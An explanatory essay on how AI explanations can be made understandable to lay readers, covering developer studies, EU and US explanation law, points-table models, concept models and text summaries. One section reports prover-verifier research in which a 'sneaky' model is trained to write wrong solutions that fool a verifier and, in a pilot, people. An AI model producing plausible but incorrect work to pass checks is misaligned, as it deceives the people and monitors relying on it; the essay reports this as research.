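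Anyone can now try the tools, however. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open models and a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Neuronpedia also lets visitors generate sentences that describe activations. Neuronpedia (2026) warns that these descriptions can be incorrect and asks for help in creating reliable tests that are hard to game. Public access lets independent specialists check published work on open models, but it doesn't give visitors the knowledge they need to read a graph.

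The reply is weaker when companies use this research to explain their models' behaviour to the public. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term aim of fully describing how networks work towards more immediate safety problems. One reason he gives is a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and to explain its causes clearly to the public. Few of the politicians, journalists and affected people who hear those conclusions could examine the activations or graphs behind them.

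Such readers can assess evidence that doesn't depend on reading the model's internals. Researchers predicted how a change inside the model would affect its answer, and readers can understand that prediction and whether it came true without knowing what an attribution graph is. The evidence about the Russian replies is even simpler, because anyone could see what was wrong with a training example that paired an English question with a Russian answer.

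## Why developers write explanations for other developers, and what the law asks of them

Developers usually decide how a company explains its model, because they choose the explanation method, run it and often write the text that goes with it. Few of them have learned to write for people outside their field.

Developers' tools make it harder to write explanations for other people. Explanation methods such as SHAP come in free programming libraries that can produce a chart from a few lines of code. The chart usually labels features with the names the developer gave them in the data and shows scores on whatever scale the model uses, often log-odds. This suits a developer looking for faults, who already knows the names and the scale, but a loan applicant given the same chart would need both explained. The developer may not notice this, because she can't easily read the chart as if she didn't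 know what they mean. The surest way to find out what is missing is to show the explanation to the people it is for, but developers often have no access to them.

### An experiment with 194 developers

A team from four US universities tested whether a written policy would improve developers' explanations. In the study, 194 graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software played the part of developers. Of the students on the course, 63 per cent had been data scientists in a job, internship or research post, and 51 per cent had been software engineers.

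The students spent about eight hours on a homework assignment about a tool that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They wrote a global explanation of the model and a local explanation of one result. The researchers analysed the global explanations written for nurses and the local ones written for patients.

In one semester, the researchers randomly gave 124 students one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Each version was either short or long, and its stated purpose was to help people work with AI, to preserve patients' dignity, or left out entirely. All versions required plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. These students assessed their own compliance, and it didn't affect their grades. The next semester, another 70 students received the long policy, and their grades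 depended partly on following it.

The wording of the policy made little difference. Students tended to report what they already understood, such as the model's accuracy, whether or not their version required it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the tool, although the policy's first sentence required this.

Grading increased compliance with almost every requirement, but only 20 per cent of the graded students listed the personal data that the tool had used, and 47 per cent gave a way to report misuse or harm. The study compared two different classes, so something other than grading could have caused the change. However, compliance didn't rise for the one requirement that the researchers had dropped in the second semester, which suggests that grading was responsible.

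The explanations themselves hardly improved with grading. The researchers judged that 88 per cent of the explanations from both semesters would probably be incomprehensible to readers without machine-learning expertise. For explanations addressed to patients, the figure was 87.7 per cent without grading and 85.7 per cent with it.

| Fault | How common it was | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it | 7% of explanations for patients, 12% for nurses | A bare list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels |
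| It required machine-learning expertise | 88% of all explanations | "Kappa" or "confusion matrix" |
| It required medical expertise | 22% of explanations for patients | "Microaneurysms", with no definition |
| It ignored how people would use the tool | 66% of all explanations | Accuracy for different groups of patients, with no advice on which groups needed extra care |

Kappa shows how a number can be correct, relevant and useless to its reader. It measures how often two judges agree, allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

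kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the disease. The tool flags 15 of them and 5 healthy people, so it is right about 90 patients. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. A nurse needs to know that the tool missed 5 of the 20 people who were ill. A confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong predictions for each category, contains that fact, but she has to know which cell to look in.

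Another student gave a SHAP chart with a feature called "image_embedding_973", which would mean nothing to a patient. Heat maps and similar pictures were much more common. In the ungraded semester, 98 per cent of the local explanations marked parts of the eye photograph, often without instructions for interpreting them. A coloured patch on the retina marks the pixels that influenced the model, but a patient could reasonably take it for the diseased area.

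A few students did much better. One began a summary with "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", then described the abnormal blood vessels and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. But the researchers also consulted clinicians, who wanted far less information than even the good explanations contained. They would normally give the result, the next step and someone to contact with questions. They would either leave out the marked image or show reference photographs of each stage of the disease for the patient to compare with her own.

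Only four of the explanations for patients met the policy's reading level, which the researchers checked with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The good summary just described has 41 words and 74 syllables in three sentences, so on its own it scores about 11 and fails. "The kappa is high" scores below 1 and passes. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so the low pass rate is weak evidence that patients would not have understood.

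The 88 per cent figure also rests on the researchers' judgement, since no patients or nurses read the explanations. The researchers had interviewed makers and users of such screening tools, and they corrected 92 of their 868 labels after rechecking them with a language model. They acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them harsher than ordinary users. Few patients are likely to know what kappa means, but some might have picked out the diagnosis and ignored the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what developers write than of how readers would understand it.

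### The ruling on a refused phone contract

The main European ruling on what counts as an intelligible explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

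The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what this required in CK's case. The expert said the information she was owed included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert said the agency should also list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

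The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is complicated.

The expert's list would have suited a statistician who wanted to verify the score, but the Court was concerned with whether CK could understand the decision well enough to contest it. So a lender can't meet its duty just by choosing a white-box model and publishing the calculation, at least if the formula is complex. The Court did not say whether a short formula like the one in the loan example would be acceptable, but the experiments with linear formulas suggest that many applicants would misread it.

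The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. CK would learn something useful from that, but she might wrongly take the features it mentions to be the most important ones, as most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed did. A company could therefore give the kind of explanation the Court suggested and still mislead its customer about why it refused her.

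The ruling does not require companies to test their explanations on customers. If a customer complains, a data protection authority or a court decides whether the explanation is good enough. This can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities then declined to enforce the decision. They said the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court may need expert help to assess the information, as the Vienna court did.

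### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person asking must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include many of those used in education, employment and essential services.

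The right covers decisions that a person takes part in, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But the bank has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which could be much less than explaining how the model reached its score. The duty falls on the bank, which may have bought the system from another company. If the developer supplied only charts meant for other developers, the bank's staff have to understand them before they can explain a decision to a customer.

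Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many rules for high-risk systems, but only those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The right is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, so the delay does not cover it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged.

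Few people may be able to use the right yet. The provision that classifies these systems as high-risk has been postponed until 2 December 2027, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. The amended Act also appears to exempt systems already in use by that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

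The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", but it doesn't require organisations to check whether customers understand them. Some countries may not yet have anyone to check either, because several had still not appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The July amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their employees knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support their employees' knowledge of it.

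### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

These notices are short and use familiar words, but they can leave out a lot. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough. Most people would guess that correctly, but they might not know which way to change a less familiar factor.

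The notice also doesn't show how the lender chose the reasons. The official interpretation lets lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. This choice can change the main reason for the loan applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment. Compared with all applicants, who average $50,000 and half a missed payment, her income lowered her log-odds by 0.5 and the missed payment by 0.45. Suppose that people who only just qualified average $44,000 and 0.2 missed payments. Compared with them, her income lowered her log-odds by only 0.2 and the missed payment by 0.72. Both reasons would fit in the letter when the model has only two features, but if it had dozens, the comparison could determine which reasons she sees.

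The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It issued another circular in 2023 to stop lenders from picking the nearest reason on a sample form when the real one wasn't listed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the 2023 circular was among the 67 documents withdrawn at the same time.

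The National Consumer Law Center points out that the withdrawal did not change the law (NCLC (2025)). The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, but *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not refusal notices. In late 2026, lenders that use black-box models therefore still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but without the guidance on how this requirement applied to algorithms. Regulation B does not require them to check whether applicants understand the reasons.

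### How far rules can improve explanations

CK's case is good evidence that legal rights matter. Without them, the credit agency could have kept its reasons to itself. Rules can also make developers include facts they would otherwise omit, as grading did in the experiment. Having to write about harms and limitations also improved the students' explanations in one way, by making them think more about how nurses would use the tool. Among the graded students, 24 per cent of the explanations for nurses still ignored this, compared with 79 per cent of the explanations for patients.

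Rules work less well when writers can't easily check whether they have followed them. A student can see whether she has listed the tool's limitations, but not whether a patient will understand them. Ungraded students often said they had complied with the policy when they clearly had not, though many admitted that they couldn't write in plain language. One complained that engineers should spend their time on systems, not documentation.

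A supporter of regulation could fairly object that a homework grade is very different from a fine. The students also had no nurses to consult and little training in writing for the public, while a large company could pay for both. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a system that included training, consultants and certification. Their results show that a policy and a modest penalty are not enough for developers working alone. Many small companies may be in that position, but a major bank probably is not.

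Even a company that spends a lot on its explanations needs a way to tell whether they work. The researchers recommend that policymakers suggest specific methods, such as interviews and controlled experiments, and say what evidence of success they will accept. They also want developers to practise explaining to intended readers, much as medical students practise on actors who play patients. The Austrian social affairs ministry has already commissioned a manual for businesses, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which covers how to answer requests under Article 86.

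EU medicines law goes further by requiring drug makers to consult patients to make sure the leaflet in the packet is clear and easy to use. Lenders could likewise show draft refusal letters to people who have applied for loans, then ask them what would have changed the decision and which of their questions the letter leaves unanswered.

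## Building models and features that non-specialists can read

If applicants misunderstand a draft refusal letter, better wording may not help, because the model may use inputs that have no everyday name or combine too many of them. Developers can address this when they build the model by changing the features, restricting the model's form or making readability part of the training. Some of these changes reduce accuracy, and researchers have often assumed that people will understand the result.

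### Features that readers recognise

Developers often transform features before training because some algorithms work better with transformed numbers. A common step is to standardise a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread. In the loan example, incomes average $50,000 and typically differ from that by $30,000, so an income of $40,000 becomes (40 − 50) / 30, or −0.33. The loan formula becomes:

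log-odds of approval = 0.5 + 1.5 × standardised income − 0.9 × missed payments

The applicant who has missed one payment still has log-odds of −0.9, but her explanation would now list an income of −0.33, which she could easily mistake for a debt. Converting the number back to dollars before showing it to her fixes this without reducing accuracy, because the model can still use the standardised version.

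Images and text are harder, because a single pixel or word fragment means little to anyone. A feature attribution is only as interpretable as the features it scores, as Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) note in *The FIX Benchmark*, citing Zytek and colleagues. Surgeons, for example, discuss where it is safe to operate in terms of organs and other structures, while a model that advises them works from pixels. Jin and colleagues want software to group the pixels into features that surgeons would recognise.

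Their benchmark, FIX, measures how well such groups match the features that experts use. It has six datasets from medicine, psychology and cosmology. In the two medical ones, experts have outlined the important structures in each image, and the benchmark compares each group of pixels with the outline it matches best:

overlap = pixels in both the group and the outline / pixels in either

Suppose software marks 6 pixels, a surgeon has outlined 8, and 4 are in both. The overlap is those 4 pixels divided by the 10 that are in either, or 0.4. Each marked pixel gets this value, each unmarked pixel gets zero, and the final score is the average over the whole image. For a 20-pixel image, that is 6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.12. Because unmarked pixels get zero, software can't score well by marking one organ and ignoring the rest. For the other four datasets, experts supplied a scoring formula instead of outlines.

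Jin and colleagues found that popular methods scored poorly on the benchmark, so software that hasn't learned from experts' outlines seems bad at finding the features experts use. The benchmark relies on the assumption that high-scoring features would help a surgeon understand a prediction better, but the score measures only agreement with experts' criteria and can't test that assumption.

It is also explicitly about features "designed by experts, for experts". Some would suit anyone, such as the categories of words, like apologies, in a dataset on politeness in online conversations. Others, such as voids and clusters in maps of the universe's mass, mean little to people who haven't studied cosmology. A patient who sees an outlined organ in a surgical image may not know what it is or why it matters, so a hospital might need different features for its surgeons and its patients.

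### Short models with whole-number points

Even a formula with familiar features is hard to use if it has dozens of terms and decimal weights. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method called RiskSLIM that produces short points tables instead. It searches for the table that minimises

average loss + C × number of terms

where every term must have a whole number of points. The loss measures how badly the table predicts past cases. For one case, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a prediction of 80 per cent for something that happened adds 0.22 and a prediction of 20 per cent adds 1.61. C is the price of an extra term. If C is 0.01, a new term must lower the average loss by more than 0.01 to be worth including. A higher C gives a shorter table, usually at some cost in accuracy.

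A rough points table for the loan example shows how using whole numbers can make a model's predictions less precise. An applicant gets one point for each full $20,000 of income and loses one for each missed payment. The log-odds are the total minus 2, so a total of 1 means a 27 per cent chance of approval and a total of 2 means 50 per cent.

| Applicant | Points | Chance from the points | Chance from the formula |
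|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, one missed payment | 2 − 1 = 1 | 27% | 29% |
| $59,000, one missed payment | 2 − 1 = 1 | 27% | 51% |
| $60,000, one missed payment | 3 − 1 = 2 | 50% | 52% |
| $118,000, one missed payment | 5 − 1 = 4 | 88% | 95% |

A bank that approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance would accept the applicant on $59,000 using the formula but refuse her using the points. RiskSLIM can avoid some of these losses because it compares whole-number tables directly on past cases instead of rounding a finished formula.

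In 2026 researchers began using language models to build such tables. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, worried that doctors under time pressure would make mistakes when adding terms like +5 and −3, so their system, AgentScore, makes every item worth one point. A language model suggests items, including ones that aren't in the raw data, such as a fall in a measurement over time. This model is given summary statistics but no patient records. Ordinary software tests each suggestion on real data and discards items that predict poorly or largely duplicate others. A second language model removes items that make no medical sense, and a third combines the rest into a short checklist.

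One of the resulting checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, a lung disease. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, expressed as a percentage of the amount expected for a healthy person.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ at least 15% below the patient's best in five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV₁ of 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |
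| **High risk** | **2 or more** |

The arithmetic is simple, but a reader still needs more information to interpret the score. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30 per cent or less also meets the 50 per cent condition, so that one measurement is enough to make a patient high-risk. The first item is ambiguous. A patient whose FEV₁ has dropped from 55 to 45 per cent has lost 10 percentage points, or 18 per cent of the earlier figure, and she scores either one point or two depending on which calculation the item refers to. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also describe the checklist as predicting death within one year in one place and within three years in another. A doctor would have to know which is correct before telling a patient about her risk.

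They compared AgentScore with other methods on eight prediction tasks using hospital patients' records. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Type of model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Formula with decimal weights | 0.72 |
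| AutoScore | Points table, often with many bands | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Checklist with one point per item | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Short points table | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Short points table | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Checklist with one point per item | 0.62 |

The simplest format therefore scored about 0.02 lower than an ordinary decision tree. None of these models is a black box, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a checklist over a black box. Most of AgentScore's success depends on testing the suggestions against data, since a language model without those checks averaged only 0.59.

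Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians four of their checklists alongside tables from FasterRisk and told them to assume that both predicted equally well. The clinicians judged the checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71 per cent of comparisons. The exercise measured their preferences, not how accurately they would have scored patients, and no patients took part.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which a language model writes prediction rules as a Python program and revises the program in response to its errors. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading methods, so using such rules may sacrifice little accuracy. But even though the program consists of explicit conditions, it is readable mainly to people who know how to code, and most doctors would need someone to turn it into a checklist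 or diagram.

### Choosing models by how quickly people can use them

RiskSLIM and AgentScore use simplicity as a substitute for readability, but there are many ways to measure simplicity. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, compared four measures, including the number of nodes in a tree and the number of features it uses, and found that the best model on one measure could rank far down on another. They also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. They therefore tested readability with people and used the results to choose the model.

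Their method scores each model by multiplying two quantities:

overall score = fit to the data × readability

A model's readability score is a time limit minus the average time people take to work out its prediction for a case. With a limit of 60 seconds, a model that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them more than 60 seconds scores zero.

The researchers first trained 500 decision trees for each dataset and kept only those that were accurate enough, which limited in advance how much accuracy could be lost. For a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, trees could reach 100 per cent accuracy, and the researchers set the minimum at 95 per cent. For census data on income, trees could reach 83 per cent, and the minimum was 80 per cent. Testing hundreds of trees on people would have been too slow, so the researchers tested one at a time, and after each test an algorithm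 used the times so far to choose a promising tree to try next.

People's times tended to fall over the ten rounds of the search. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one that used the fewest features for the income data. This suggests that no single measure of simplicity works for every dataset, but the evidence is weak because only seven people tested the income trees and nine the mushroom trees, and the differences were not statistically significant. All the participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, so the search found trees that suited specialists.

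Lage and colleagues had hoped to use ordinary online workers. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one tree, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds with another that had longer paths. People's times varied too much for the researchers to tell whether one tree was faster to use. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000, which was too much for such noisy results. A bank could afford far larger groups. It could also recruit people who have applied for loans, which would fit the researchers' advice to test models on their eventual users.

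Speed is also only part of understanding. The participants were right more than 85 per cent of the time, so they weren't just guessing quickly. But someone can follow a tree quickly and correctly and still think its top question matters most, as people did in the experiments with school and property workers. The method would work with other measures. For example, a lender could choose the model for which the most applicants correctly say what would have changed their result.

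### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Language models can explain their answers in words, but training them only to get the right answer can make those explanations harder to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. Its answers became more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible.

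The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power to train initially. Training goes through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, training favours correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it favours incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
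3. The sneaky solutions become training material for the next verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful solution after five rounds gives each person's age in turn, ending with 5 × 9 = 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contains an obvious arithmetic error, 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round has correct arithmetic but wrongly sets Shawna's age at five times Aliya's, which is easier to miss because the number five appears in the problem.

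To test whether this training also helped people, the researchers asked 75 human trainers to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had nearly 16,000 judgements. People made almost twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on those from the original model. When the model was trained with the verifier, people's accuracy improved from round to round and ended at about the same level as with the original model.

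The method therefore prevented a loss of readability more than it improved on the starting point. It also raised the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, to about 60 per cent compared with 80. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

This is better evidence than most readability research offers, because people had to judge whether a solution was right and the researchers knew the answer. But it covers easy maths under a strict time limit, and training requires problems with known answers. The sneaky role may also teach a model to fool people. In a pilot with ten people, incorrect solutions became harder to spot in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so growing skill or tiredness could have affected the results.

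A solution that people can check also doesn't necessarily describe how the model found the answer. This matters little in maths, where a valid solution is convincing no matter who wrote it. But a refused loan applicant can't work out the correct credit score herself, so a clear and plausible explanation of the refusal is no use to her unless it describes what the model did.

### Later work on readable reasoning

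In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and training penalises the translator if it changes the answer. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, 57.0 per cent of the solver's answers were correct, as were 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions. A single model that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way got 22.3 per cent right.

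The tax had almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They looked at examples and found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The translator also has to preserve only the solver's final answer, not its reasoning, so its output, like other post-hoc explanations, may not match the solver's calculation.

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning that is most useful for training them may be harder for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of written reasoning. Three of the four learned most from the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, 25 for each kind. The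 ratings measured only how well people thought they understood it. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for short, correct reasoning produced by a conventional program. The program's reasoning was among the least useful for training.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used weaker language models in place of human readers. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a stronger model's reasoning and checked each time whether it could reach the right answer. Among 12 open models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last on this test, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, came first. Across all 12, accuracy had only a modest negative correlation (−0.39) with how much the reasoning helped weak models. A capable model's reasoning therefore need not be hard to follow, at least for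 another model. Roytburg and colleagues did not test whether people also found Kimi's reasoning easier to follow, and its length and repetition might put them off.

### Models that work through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates whether each named concept on a list is present, such as a wing colour or beak shape in a photograph of a bird. It then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Researchers choose the concepts before training, so they know what those parts of the network are meant to represent. In most other networks, even ones with few connections, they have to work this out. People can also change an estimate that looks wrong and see whether the prediction changes.

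Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with specialists and with lay people. In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. The model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and suggested whether the condition was malignant. Participants could correct the concept estimates with sliders. In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card.

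Some blackjack players saw only the suggested move, while others also saw the concepts. The researchers made one version of the model less accurate on purpose. The table shows how often the players chose the best move.

| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts seems to have helped, but each group had only about 13 people. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042). A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

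Changing a model's concepts may not help much. In the skin study, doctors changed a concept 93 times, but the model's diagnosis changed only 14 times. Their corrections often made the list of concepts more accurate without making the diagnosis more accurate, apparently because the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped doctors judge when to trust the model, which was right on 70 per cent of the images. Doctors agreed with its first suggestion on 66 per cent of the images for which they used the sliders and on 82 per cent of the others. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they may have used them mainly when they already doubted the model. Their own diagnoses were about equally accurate with the sliders (79 per cent) and without them (78 per cent).

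In the blackjack study, players agreed with the model 87 per cent of the time when they used the sliders, compared with 77 per cent without them. The 87 per cent includes matches with either the original suggestion or one that appeared after the player changed the concepts. Agreement with the original suggestion was 77 per cent in both cases, so some players may have moved the sliders until the model suggested what they already wanted to do.

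Every group in both studies used a concept model, so neither study measured any loss of accuracy from using one instead of an ordinary network. The researchers also inferred people's understanding of the model from their decisions, their agreement with the model and a questionnaire about the explanations, rather than testing it directly. On that questionnaire, blackjack players with the accurate model gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1 if they had seen the concepts and 0.74 if they had seen no explanation.

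The models were also only partly readable, because a small neural network turned the concepts into a prediction. People could see that the model had detected "scale", but they could find out how much this counted towards its diagnosis only by moving the sliders. A developer could instead use a points table for that step, which would show the weight of every concept, though a patient would still need someone to explain what "scale" means.

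## Putting explanations into plain language and conversation

A bank that doesn't want to rebuild a working model can instead change how it presents the model's explanations, for example by replacing a chart with sentences or letting applicants ask questions. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and language models have made it easy to do. But new wording doesn't change which questions an explanation can validly answer, so people may find the explanation easier to read and still draw the wrong conclusions.

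### Text, charts and shorter summaries

Schulze-Weddige and Zylowski (2022) ran an early test of common explanation tools on people without AI training, reported in *User Study on the Effects Explainable AI Visualizations on Non-experts*. They concluded that explanations are easier to understand if they use natural language and familiar formats and let people ask for more detail.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared text and chart explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about invented patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts for some patients. For others, they saw a simpler kind of feature attribution called Occlusion-1, either as a chart or as a list of sentences.

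Occlusion-1 replaces one feature's value with a reference value, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction changes. The loan applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment has a 28.9 per cent chance of approval. With an average income, she would have a 40.1 per cent chance, so Occlusion-1 gives her income a contribution of −11.2 percentage points. SHAP gives it −11.8.

Participants rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10.

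| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated the text significantly higher than the SHAP charts. The public also rated it higher than the Occlusion-1 charts, which contained the same numbers as the text, so they were probably responding to the format.

The researchers measured understanding by asking people to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options. People did no better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. The analysis combined people who read the text with people who saw the charts, so it can't show whether text improved understanding.

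The sentences also make it very easy to add the increases together by mistake. One invented patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, and her estimated risk was 31.9 per cent. According to the text, difficulty swallowing added 30.8 percentage points, her age 28.7 and indigestion 22.1. With smoking and loss of appetite, the increases add up to 110.6 points, far more than her whole risk. Each figure is correct by itself. Without difficulty swallowing, for example, her risk would be only 1.1 per cent. But the factors strengthen one another in the model, so the increases count much of the same risk more than once. The accompanying note explained that the other features stayed the same in each comparison, but it didn't warn readers against adding the figures together.

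Rago and colleagues cite two experiments with mixed results for text explanations. In one, lay people preferred pictures but misread them often, and more often than text. In the other, people understood interactive explanations better than text.

*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes software that summarises the output of a model with 301 rules for predicting arm lymphoedema, a side effect of breast cancer treatment. The software groups related inputs into factors, such as smoking or type of radiotherapy, and scores each factor by how widely it appears in the rules that apply to the patient. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, compared the raw rules with a chart and a list of these scores. They rated both summaries as more interpretable and more useful than the rules, and the experts'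 ratings didn't differ significantly from the others'. However, shorter content can leave out facts that readers need.

The study did not test whether anyone understood the summaries. One list gave a patient's risk as 27 per cent and included the entry "never smoker" with a weight of 77 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that never having smoked had increased her risk, but the score doesn't show whether a factor raised or lowered it. The formula also doesn't always work as intended. If seven rules of equal weight and length apply to a patient, a factor that appears once in one rule scores higher than one that appears once in each of four. People looking at the list couldn't have noticed this, so their ratings aren't evidence that the simplification was accurate.

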